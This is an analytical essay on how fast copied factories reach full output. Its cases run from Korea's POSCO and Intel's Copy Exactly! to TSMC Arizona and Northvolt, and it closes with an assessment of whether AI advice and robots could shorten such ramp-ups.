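Many of the contracts date from the Heavy and Chemical Industry Drive of 1973–1979, when the government directed cheap credit and other support to industries such as steel, shipbuilding and electronics. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) used the start and end of the drive to estimate its effects. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive, industries that bought their products also benefited, and the gains outlasted the drive. In a simulation by Choi and Shim, heavy manufacturing's share of the economy ends up 27 percent smaller without the subsidies. Neither result shows how quickly individual plants reached full output.

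Choi and Shim (2024), in *From Adoption to Innovation*, found that Korean firms gained less from foreign technology as they caught up, and that foreign sellers charged them more because they were now competitors. Similarly, Japanese steelmakers had become reluctant to help POSCO with its second works, at Kwangyang, so POSCO bought most of the technology in Europe.

### Why was Korea so fast?

Schooling clearly helped by supplying people who could learn quickly, but firms still had to give them something to work on. One of POSCO's first plant managers recalled that many educated Koreans were out of work and eager to learn. Korea had trained naval architects since the 1940s without building large ships. Of Seoul National University's graduates in the subject up to 1977, only 23 percent were still in shipbuilding, compared with 57 percent at the University of Tokyo.

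Korea's closeness to Japan made it cheap to send trainees and bring in engineers, and many older Koreans had learned Japanese under colonial rule. Brazil is a rough comparison, because Japanese steelmakers also helped build its Usiminas works, founded in 1958. Japanese engineers stayed directly responsible for production there for some time after the plant was fully running, and they kept helping for many years. This is consistent with proximity having helped Korea, but Usiminas was also partly Japanese-owned, and its Japanese owners had less reason to hand over control. Turkey had no such owners, yet it still imported technology for each new steelworks or expansion because its own engineers had not learned to design them. So POSCO's decision to involve its staff in every stage of the work probably mattered too.

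Exporting put pressure on Hyundai's shipyard because foreign buyers inspected the work and could refuse a late ship. POSCO also exported from the start, and more than 40 percent of its shipments went abroad in 1974 and 1975. It faced pressure at home too, because its managers felt they had to perform well to win the contract for the second steelworks. But the state also softened market pressure. When buyers rejected Hyundai's tankers, it required Korean ships to carry Korea's crude oil, which gave the tankers work.

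Subsidies made these projects possible. POSCO received cheap loans, a port, roads, a railway line and discounts of 20 to 50 percent on several public services. But money alone does not explain why firms learned. Choi and Shim's estimates barely changed when they allowed for government credit and export promotion, so the technology itself seems to have made a difference.

The most serious doubt concerns the choice of cases, because POSCO, Hyundai and Samsung are famous for having succeeded. The Korea Shipbuilding and Engineering Corporation, which the government owned until 1968, had the same schools, the same neighbour and more than 30 years of experience. It lost about a third of its most experienced people to Hyundai and declared bankruptcy in 1987. Hyundai's own marine-engine company was still charging more than its Japanese competitors eight years after it opened. Even POSCO's speed depends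 on the starting date used. The government had tried and failed five times since 1958 to build an integrated steelworks, so Korea took about 15 years to get its first one, including 39 months of construction at the end.

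## Copying chip and battery factories in the 2020s

A chipmaker building a new factory usually copies one of its own, whereas POSCO's engineers had to learn steelmaking from other companies. The chipmaker starts with every drawing, recipe and machine setting, and it can send people who run the original factory. If missing documents were the main obstacle to copying, these new factories should reach full output soon after their machines are installed.

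A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in hundreds of steps on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its yield is the share of finished chips that work. A small error in one step may show up as a fault only many steps later, so a new fab can follow the manual and still have a poor yield.

### What Intel copies

Intel once let each factory adjust a new process to its own equipment and habits. In one generation of chips, the second and third factories to adopt a process needed several months of emergency work to catch up with the first. In the next generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original yields took about a year. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, reviewed Intel's experience and concluded that uncontrolled innovation by engineers can limit output while a process is moving into production.

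Intel's remedy, Copy Exactly!, requires a new factory to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. It allows exceptions only when copying is physically impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage. Intel even copied the colour of workers' gloves, according to China Daily (2006), and employees spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon learning their part of a new process. Many engineers disliked the rule. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls that the 21 people at a meeting asked for a vote, and that the executive agreed but claimed 22 votes, enough to overrule them all.

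Engineers compare the new factory with the original at four levels:

1. Physical inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
2. The result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. Small test structures that combine several steps.
4. The finished chips.

If the two factories differ at any level, engineers must find the cause rather than adjust something else to compensate. If a film comes out too thin, for example, running the machine longer would correct the thickness, but the extra heat might damage another layer that nobody is measuring.

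Exact copying also makes faults easier to trace. If a factory differs from the original in ten ways, testing each difference alone takes ten experiments, and testing every pair takes another 45. With two differences, three experiments are enough. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal lines on one generation of chips, Intel's engineers had only two plausible causes to check. The cause was a typing error in a recipe, and they solved the problem within a week.

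The rule still lets engineers propose changes during a transfer, but the original factory and the copy have to adopt them together, usually within a week. Production engineers lead improvements only after the new factory is running steadily at high volume.

According to Intel's figures, the first two factories to copy a process this way matched the development line's yields from the start. But this evidence compares one generation of chips with another, so some of the gain may come from greater experience.

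### When it pays to postpone improvements

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, built a mathematical model to work out when a factory should leave its process alone. The model separates how well the staff carry out a recipe from how good the recipe is:

change in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × recipe change

cost of a good chip = cost of making any chip ÷ yield

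The constant a measures how quickly the factory learns, and b measures how much of its knowledge a new recipe makes obsolete. Yield rises with knowledge, but each additional gain in knowledge raises it by less. Recipe changes lower the cost of making a chip. The firm chooses its output, learning effort and recipe changes to maximize profit over the product's life.

Suppose a chip costs $60 to make and the yield is 60 percent, so each good chip costs $100. A better recipe would cut the $60 to $57 but make some of the operators' experience useless. If the yield fell to 50 percent as a result, a good chip would cost $114. Later, when the yield has reached 90 percent, the same change might lower it only to 88 percent, and the cost of a good chip would fall from about $67 to $65.

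In one of Terwiesch and Xu's simulations, a firm that starts with little knowledge makes no recipe changes for the first two periods and invests heavily in learning. Freezing the recipe is more worthwhile when the process is hard to learn and easily disrupted. It is also more worthwhile when the product has a short life or demand is growing fast, because early losses of output are then more expensive. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the change itself would cost nothing. In a pilot plant, where only the final result matters, the best policy in the model is to learn and change the recipe at a steady rate from the start.

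The model explains why a freeze can make sense but does not test whether Intel's method works better than the alternatives. It assumes that changing a recipe teaches the staff nothing, which favours delaying changes. The Intel Foundation also paid for part of the research. Most other chipmakers knew about the method but preferred to make changes sooner, and one supplier complained that the method left Intel with some of the oldest equipment in the business.

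### TSMC's factory in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, and until recently it made nearly all of its most advanced ones in Taiwan. In May 2020 it announced a factory in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month, with production starting in 2024 (TSMC 2020). It chose to build through a wholly owned subsidiary, as companies usually do when a process is hard to teach.

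| Date | Progress of the first Arizona fab |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the project |
| April 2021 | Construction starts, and American recruits begin arriving in Taiwan for training |
| Late 2022 | Trainees and Taiwanese staff begin moving to Arizona |
| July 2023 | TSMC postpones production to 2025 |
| April 2024 | The fab starts making engineering wafers to test the process |
| Late 2024 | Volume production begins |

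In October 2024, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still expected volume production to begin in early 2025 (Hawkins 2024, *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* later gave the official date as late 2024. Going by that date, the fab took about three years from the start of construction to its first test wafers, and only about eight more months to reach volume production.

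A fab can start volume production before it reaches its rated capacity, and it is unclear when this one first processed 20,000 wafers in a month. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each chip covers 100 square millimetres, about 640 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 90 percent, Apple's order would need roughly 14,500 wafers a month, or fewer if many of the chips are smaller. Together with orders from the fab's other customers, that would be a large part of the planned output.

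### How TSMC trained the staff

TSMC sent about 600 American recruits to its plant in Tainan for 12 to 18 months, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Many were recent graduates, and most spoke no Chinese. Rest of World, a magazine that interviewed more than 20 current and former employees, found that some trainees relied on Google Translate and attended meetings in Mandarin where they could follow only the slides. Some said they mostly watched and rarely got to solve problems themselves. The Chinese trainees at Kharkiv, by contrast, had studied Russian first and worked on the assembly line.

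The company also sent many experienced people to Arizona, and in early 2024 about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. By May 2025 more than half of the 3,000 employees were American hires, and most of the Taiwanese were there temporarily to train them, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). So even to copy its own factory, the company needed more than 1,000 people from Taiwan on site, and it may struggle to send that many to several new sites at once.

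In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the Arizona yield was about 4 percentage points above that of comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant quoted by Hawkins. But Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, point out that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan. Arizona was also making mostly small chips of about 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800 square millimetres.

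Chip size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90 percent for a 100-square-millimetre chip and 45 percent for an 800-square-millimetre chip. A gap of 4 points therefore means little unless both fabs were making the same chips. Officials later described the yields as comparable to Taiwan's, which is a safer claim and still an impressive result for a new workforce.

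### Building delays and learning delays

Most of the delay came before the fab made its first wafer. Wei said that building the fab took at least twice as long as in Taiwan because of permits and local regulations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*. TSMC spent $35 million working out 18,000 rules to meet the requirements. The engineering company Exyte says a fab usually takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to slow permits and to American crews not working around the clock.

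A shortage of know-how also slowed construction. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman blamed the delay on a lack of workers who could install specialised equipment, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. The United States had not opened a major new chip plant since 2013, so few Americans had recent experience building one. Goodman's *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America* reports that TSMC brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan. Local unions objected, and TSMC promised to give preference to American workers.

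As at Stalingrad, many of the operators had arrived before their machines, so they were not holding up the project at this stage, and TSMC could give some of them other useful work. Rest of World found that engineers who were supposed to run the production lines had to oversee construction workers or work remotely for the plant in Tainan.

Copying the Taiwanese design also caused problems. Keeping the production process unchanged protects the yield, but the building still has to comply with local law. A fire protection engineer told Goodman that managers refused to change the sprinkler system to meet American safety codes and later had to spend a six-figure sum correcting it.

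TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on the industrial gas company Linde in Arizona. In 2025, after the Arizona fab had opened, an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, according to Patel and colleagues.

TSMC had also learned from WaferTech, a joint venture it set up in Washington State in 1996. The venture took four years to reach normal operation, and its profit margins were still 20 to 25 percent below those in Taiwan on the same products. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later said the company had been naive to expect costs similar to Taiwan's. The comparison suggests that preparation helped in Arizona, but far larger subsidies and demand for advanced chips also helped.

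The second Arizona fab shows how much work remains after a building is finished. Builders completed the structure in 2025, and TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that strong demand led TSMC to bring volume production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027. The original target had been 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 without announcing a production date.

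TSMC will probably continue to start newer processes in Taiwan. Wei has said that the company first has to increase output of a new process at a fab close to its research staff. Arizona's first fab therefore shows how quickly an experienced owner can copy a mature process, and a new process would probably take longer.

### Northvolt

The Swedish battery maker Northvolt had plenty of money and modern equipment but no working factory of its own to copy. Two former Tesla executives founded it in 2016, and it raised about $15 billion in equity, loans and public support. Its plant at Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, made its first battery cell in December 2021. In 2023 the plant produced less than 1 percent of its planned initial capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year.

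In June 2024 BMW cancelled a €2 billion order with Northvolt. That November Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection in the United States, with about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion in debt. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

Cheap Chinese batteries and weak demand for electric cars made it harder for Northvolt to raise more money, but they cannot explain its low output in 2023, when it still had large orders that it could not fill. Many of its lines must have been stopped, running slowly or not yet ready for production, because poor yields alone would not have cut output so far. A plant that runs at full speed and scraps half its cells still delivers 50 percent of its capacity.

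Lack of know-how is a more convincing explanation. Northvolt bought much of its equipment from Wuxi Lead, a Chinese manufacturer, and hired engineers who had worked for Asian battery companies. But it was developing its own cells and production process, so the engineers could not simply reproduce a process they had already run together. An equipment supplier may know how to start a coating machine without knowing how to make a new cell design on a whole line of machines.

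Management made the problem harder by trying to do too much at once. Northvolt was also making battery materials, developing recycling and planning factories in Germany and Canada. These projects took money and experienced people from Skellefteå. The effects of limited know-how and overexpansion are difficult to separate, because a company with few experts loses more by spreading them across several sites.

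A working original might have helped, but would not have guaranteed success. The encyclopedia entry *Copy Exactly!* says that the American battery maker A123 reproduced its South Korean operations on a larger scale in the United States, with help from Korean engineers who knew the process. In 2012 A123 had to replace defective batteries because of a wrongly calibrated welding machine at its Michigan plant, and it went bankrupt later that year.

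In August 2025 another American company, Lyten, agreed to buy Northvolt's factories in Sweden and Germany. How quickly the same equipment reaches full output under new managers would be better evidence of what went wrong than Northvolt's accounts.

### When the experts have to leave

On 4 September 2025, American immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. They detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans. Many of the Koreans worked for LG or its contractors and were there to install equipment and prepare it for production. The US government accused them of working illegally or overstaying their visas, while lawyers for some of them said their visas allowed the work. Most of the Koreans flew home about a week later.

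Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months, because most of the people needed for the final work were not in the United States. As in Arizona, the shortage was of installers and came before regular production began. Hyundai had a reason to stress the damage, and demand for electric cars was also weakening, so the raid may not fully explain any later delay. American officials later confirmed that visitors on short-term business visas could install and service equipment their company had sold.

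Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Apple's iPhones, lost experts at a later stage. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that over about two months it had told more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians to leave its iPhone factories in southern India. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from sending skilled workers and equipment abroad. Bloomberg's sources expected the recall to make the assembly lines less efficient but not to affect the quality of the phones.

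The factories kept working after the Chinese experts left. Apple had all four iPhone 17 models made in India before their launch that September, the first time it had done so for a whole range. Foxconn had been assembling iPhones in India since 2019, and Taiwanese engineers stayed to support the local staff. Nobody knows how much the factories would have produced if the Chinese experts had stayed, so this does not show that the experts had become unnecessary.

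Georgia and India differed much as China's steel plants did after the Soviet withdrawal of 1960. Losing foreign experts does the most damage when they have not yet installed the equipment or trained the people who will run it. Planners can reduce the risk by getting visas for installers early, training local replacements before the last experts leave, and hiring experts from more than one country.

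### China's prototype lithography machine

Former employees can also carry know-how to a competitor. Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from supplying any to China.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography parts while cameras filmed their desks. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These details came mostly from anonymous sources,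 and outsiders could not inspect the machine.

The former employees could explain how the parts of the machine fit together and which approaches had already failed. The engineers who copied the B-29 had to work out this kind of information from the aircraft itself. The former employees' knowledge probably helped most with the light source, which produces light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. One of the recruits, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light-source technology.

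They could not bring ASML's suppliers with them. EUV light does not pass through ordinary lenses, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss. If each of ten mirrors reflects 70 percent of the light, 2.8 percent gets through. At 65 percent each, 1.3 percent gets through, so a small weakness in every mirror would more than halve the machine's light. The Chinese team had research institutes working on optics, but according to the investigation it struggled to match the precision of the Western parts. It also took components from older ASML machines and bought Japanese parts second-hand, which may be enough for one prototype but not for regular production.

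A machine with working optics still has to print accurate patterns for months with few interruptions before a factory can depend on it. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines did not appear until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time because it knows that the approach works and employs some of the people who developed it. But it still has to build a supply chain and learn to keep the machine running, and a few former ASML employees can do only part of that work.

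## Whether AI could absorb known designs faster

An experienced engineer can help at only one site at a time, and Fiat's own car models suffered while its best engineers were busy with Togliatti. An AI system with the same knowledge could advise a hundred plants at once. If AI could also run the robots that do the manual work, an AI-directed production ramp-up might avoid much of the delay of earlier ones.

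### The case for speed

Some writers on AI expect an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical output grows many times faster than today. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe it starting with human workers following AI instructions. They argue this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robots.

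*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the robots could multiply. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The estimate uses the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With robots and computer chips in place of human labour, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with realistic construction times.

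Binder assumes no new technology, so the growth comes from building more plants of kinds that already exist. Such an economy would be going through thousands of catch-up ramps at once. But Binder gives no separate figure for start-up, and a simple calculation shows that this could matter. Suppose output would double in a year if every new plant reached full output immediately, but each one instead climbs steadily to full output over 18 months. Ignoring wear, the growth rate g then satisfies:

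g = 0.69 × (1 − e^(−1.5g)) / (1.5g)

where 0.69 is the growth rate that doubles output in a year. The solution is about 0.49, so output doubles every 17 months. With a three-month start-up it would double every 13 months.

To shorten start-up that much, AI would have to supply know-how quickly, and the case for speed rests on four premises about how it could:

- AI can read all the documents about a process.
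- It can advise every worker at every plant at the same time.
- Once one robot has learned a skill, others can receive a copy.
- AI can work out whatever nobody wrote down, from experiments and the plant's own data.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that office jobs and engineering depend on tacit knowledge, as manual work does, so an AI that could do every remote job would already have shown that it can acquire such knowledge.

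*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits that slow automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. According to the post, *AI 2027* disputes the limits on research. Even if the scenario is right about those limits, somebody still has to build the factories and start them up.

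### The case for delay

Much of what a plant's staff know is not written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

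A copy also runs on different materials in a different place. The early oxygen furnace suited Japan's low-phosphorus ore, and a steelworks with other ore would have had to adjust the process by running it. Such trials take time, however clever the planner is. If a furnace lining needs a month of use to show whether it works, testing six linings one after another takes six months. Testing them all at once would take one month, but someone would first have to build six furnaces.

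Simulation can replace some of these trials. But Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics research would still need expensive real-world feedback, while an automated AI researcher could test its ideas entirely on a computer. A simulated furnace is useful only if its designers understand why the real one behaves as it does, and they often don't during start-up.

Owners may also keep their data private. According to Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, TSMC protects much of its process knowledge as trade secrets instead of patenting it, tracks those secrets formally, and rewards the employees who develop them. An AI company could not find this material on the internet.

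### What AI could learn from documents and records

AI would clearly help with reading and translation. It could have interpreted for the Soviet experts in China or the American recruits in Tainan, and it can answer readers' questions about a foreign manual in their own language. The gains in Karelia depended heavily on a shared language, so better translation alone might help a lot.

Reading faster does not help when the information is missing, and the manuals that Soviet buyers received were often incomplete. Chinese steel plants that received machines and blueprints without training also saw no lasting gain.

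Writers disagree about how much know-how is missing from today's AI training data. Soft Machines says the knowledge needed to build an advanced factory is largely in the heads of engineers who have built and run one. The LessWrong essay doubts that so much is missing from the vast amount of text and video used to train AI, but gives no argument. Soft Machines is more convincing about advanced factories, because firms have little reason to publish their machine settings or details of failed batches.

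But a modern plant also records far more than Stalingrad did. A fab stores the temperatures, pressures and gas flows for every wafer, along with the test results of the finished chips. An AI with ten years of these records could find links between settings and faults that no engineer had noticed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects companies to train AI on such knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

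The records would help most when an owner copies its own factory, as TSMC did in Arizona. A newcomer such as Northvolt would have to buy records or generate its own. Even the owner's records would lack some information, because no sensor captures it. For example, a machinist can feel with a fingertip a step of a thousandth of an inch that a camera would miss.

### Advising workers: evidence from a call centre and a laboratory

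*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known evidence that AI can pass on experienced workers' practice. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on past conversations to identify which replies tended to solve customers' problems. During each conversation, it suggested replies that the agent could use or ignore.

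Agents using the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. During outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from it.

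The AI learned what the best call-centre agents did from examples, so nobody had to write it down. A new factory needs something close to this. But learning this way is unusually easy in a call centre, because everything the agents do is text and the outcome of each case is clear within hours. A foundry, for example, has no such record of how its best moulder judges damp sand.

A controlled trial of hands-on work had a less encouraging result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out standard biology tasks in a laboratory. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group had higher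 success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The trial is weak evidence about what AI could teach a novice today, because the participants used models that are now well over a year old and current ones are much more capable. It does show that the call-centre gains can't be assumed for manual work, where the adviser often can't see what the learner is doing wrong. A head-mounted camera would remove part of that problem.

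One of Binder's main arguments is that if some tasks resist automation, workers released from other jobs could do them. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. However, the Georgia battery plant lacked people who knew its equipment, not people in general. A former accountant could replace a Korean installer only if AI could teach or direct the work quickly.

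Cotra and Lee both think AI could direct human workers well before full automation. Lee puts the chance of AI that can sustain itself without people within 20 years at less than 10 percent, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee accepts that AI could in theory direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered across the world.

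### What robots could do by late 2026

*The AI industrial explosion part 5* estimates how much of the work in a self-reproducing industrial economy needs robots by sorting tasks according to what automating them would require. More than half of the tasks would either disappear or could be done remotely. Operating machines such as cranes makes up another 6 percent, inspecting things or reading instruments 8 percent, and manual work 33 percent.

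In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots. The company had tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order they were needed on the line, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line, according to the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报.

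Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the time each task took or the speed of the line. It is also unclear whether the 96 percent applies to single brackets or whole containers. If it applies to single brackets, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only 66 percent of the time (0.96 to the power 10). Mercedes-Benz already knew how to run these lines, so the test shows that a robot can learn a job in a working plant, but not that it can help a new plant reach full output.

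Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, dirty sensors and the effects of running for weeks.

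On real two-armed robots, the same model completed 41.2 percent of attempts at 16 tasks, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). XDOF, a robotics company, ran the test with 30 attempts at each task. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

These abilities are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. If the recent pace continued for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot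 tasks remain unsolved. A forecast based on today's failures could be out of date within months. But the benchmarks mostly measure handling objects, while much of the work during start-up is finding out why a line keeps making bad parts.

Installation, maintenance and repair are probably the hardest work to automate. The LessWrong essay puts them at about 6 percent of all labour and singles out jobs that people do by feel, such as fastening a connector they cannot see. It suggests designing new plants so that robots can swap whole modules. That would help with new designs, but a team copying an existing plant would have to redesign the equipment first and lose some of the benefit of copying. Even a small share of the labour can determine when a plant is finished, as with the installers at the Georgia battery plant.

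### Copying a skill from one robot to another

Each worker has to learn a skill individually, and a plant loses that skill when the worker leaves, as many did at Stalingrad. A robot's skill is stored in software, so a new plant could in principle start with the skills of the best existing plant and keep them when workers leave.

Some of this already works. Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred skills from a two-armed robot with simple grippers to a humanoid with more complicated hands, without special tuning. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. In the test by Artificial Analysis, the model began each attempt on a new scene with a copy of the files it had written during practice.

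However, a robot's skill may work less well on a machine with slightly different wear, or with a softer grade of steel. Intel found that new fabs could struggle with a process that already worked elsewhere in the company, so even a perfect copy of a skill would need checking at each site. Errors would also spread as easily as skills, so a bad welding setting sent to 50 plants overnight could do far more damage than one badly taught welder.

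Each copy of the software also needs a robot to control. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gears used in robot joints, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. It projects that suppliers will raise this limit over the coming years. Until they do, people will have to do much of the manual work.

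### How much time faster learning would save

Suppose a copy would take time T without AI. A share s of that time depends on acquiring know-how, and AI makes this part k times faster. The new time is:

T(1 − s + s/k)

If we assume s = 0.3 and k = 10, the new time is 0.7T + 0.03T = 0.73T, so the ramp is about 1.4 times as fast. The earlier 57-month example would take about 42 months. Even if AI supplied all the know-how instantly, it would still take about 40 months.

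The value of s varies greatly between projects. At Pohang, construction took 39 months and full production followed about four months later, so start-up was 9 percent of the total time. At Stalingrad, the buildings took eleven months and the plant took another 22 to reach its designed rate, so start-up was two-thirds of the total.

Start-up's share is only a rough guide to s, though. Stalingrad also lacked good steel and decent housing, which AI advice could not have supplied, so s was probably lower than two-thirds there. At Pohang, s was probably higher than 9 percent, because the engineers also needed know-how for design and installation, and the operators learned their jobs during construction.

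The call-centre study gives a rough starting point for k. New agents with AI took two months to reach a standard that took others more than six, so k was about 3. It could be very different in a steelworks. The table shows how much faster the whole ramp becomes under different assumptions.

| Share of time that depends on know-how (s) | AI makes that part 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
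|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.3 | 1.25 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

When s is small, better AI makes little difference to the finish date. AI would save the most time for an inexperienced buyer with a finished building and a struggling crew, and less for a well-prepared company like POSCO.

### If robots build the plant, or one plant teaches the next

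Robots could also shorten construction. If c is the share of time spent on design, delivery and construction that does not depend on know-how, and robots make that part m times faster, the new time is:

T(1 − s − c + s/k + c/m)

With s = 0.3, k = 10, c = 0.5 and m = 2, the total falls to 0.48T, or about 27 months in the same example. If robots made construction four times faster, the total would be 20 months. However good the robots are, the overall speed-up can't exceed five times, because a fifth of the original time goes to things such as negotiation and permits.

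Doubling the speed of construction may not require robots. Epoch AI gives typical factory build times of 6 to 12 months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Faster permits and round-the-clock crews might therefore speed up Western construction as much as robots would, though building this fast can raise costs.

Building the same plant repeatedly can shorten the learning even without AI. In the 57-month example with s = 0.3, know-how accounts for about 17 months. If we again assume a figure, and each new copy needs 30 percent less of this time than the one before, the learning takes about four months by the fifth plant and the whole copy takes 44. That is close to the 42 months the first copy would take with AI at k = 10. A country that has already built several identical plants therefore has less to gain from AI advice than one building its first.

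But people need years to collect those lessons. If each plant had to reach full output before work on the next began, the fifth would be finished about 20 years after the project started. AI could pass a lesson from one plant to all the others the same day, so the plants could start up together and their operators could still learn from each other. This may be the strongest argument for AI in a large programme, provided the plants are similar enough to have the same faults and their owners agree to share data. Competing owners might refuse, as the British laser laboratories did.

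### Questions to put to a forecast

A forecast of an AI-directed ramp should be able to answer the following questions.

- **Has anyone started up this design before?** A design that has run at full scale elsewhere comes with known faults and proven remedies. A prototype or a new product on familiar machines does not, and the forecast should allow more time for trials.
- **Who has run it, and will they help?** The answer should name the people or the company, and say whether they can visit, hire out staff or connect their AI to the new plant. If the only experts work for a competitor, the planner should assume that the new plant will have to rediscover much of what they know.
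- **What data exist, and who owns them?** Manuals are much less useful than years of machine settings, failed batches and repairs. The data should also come from similar equipment and materials.
- **Which stage is longest?** If it is waiting for permits or transformers, a better adviser for the operators won't bring the finish date forward by much.
- **What has the AI or robot already done in a working plant?** A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the speed, the hours between failures and a count of how often people stepped in.
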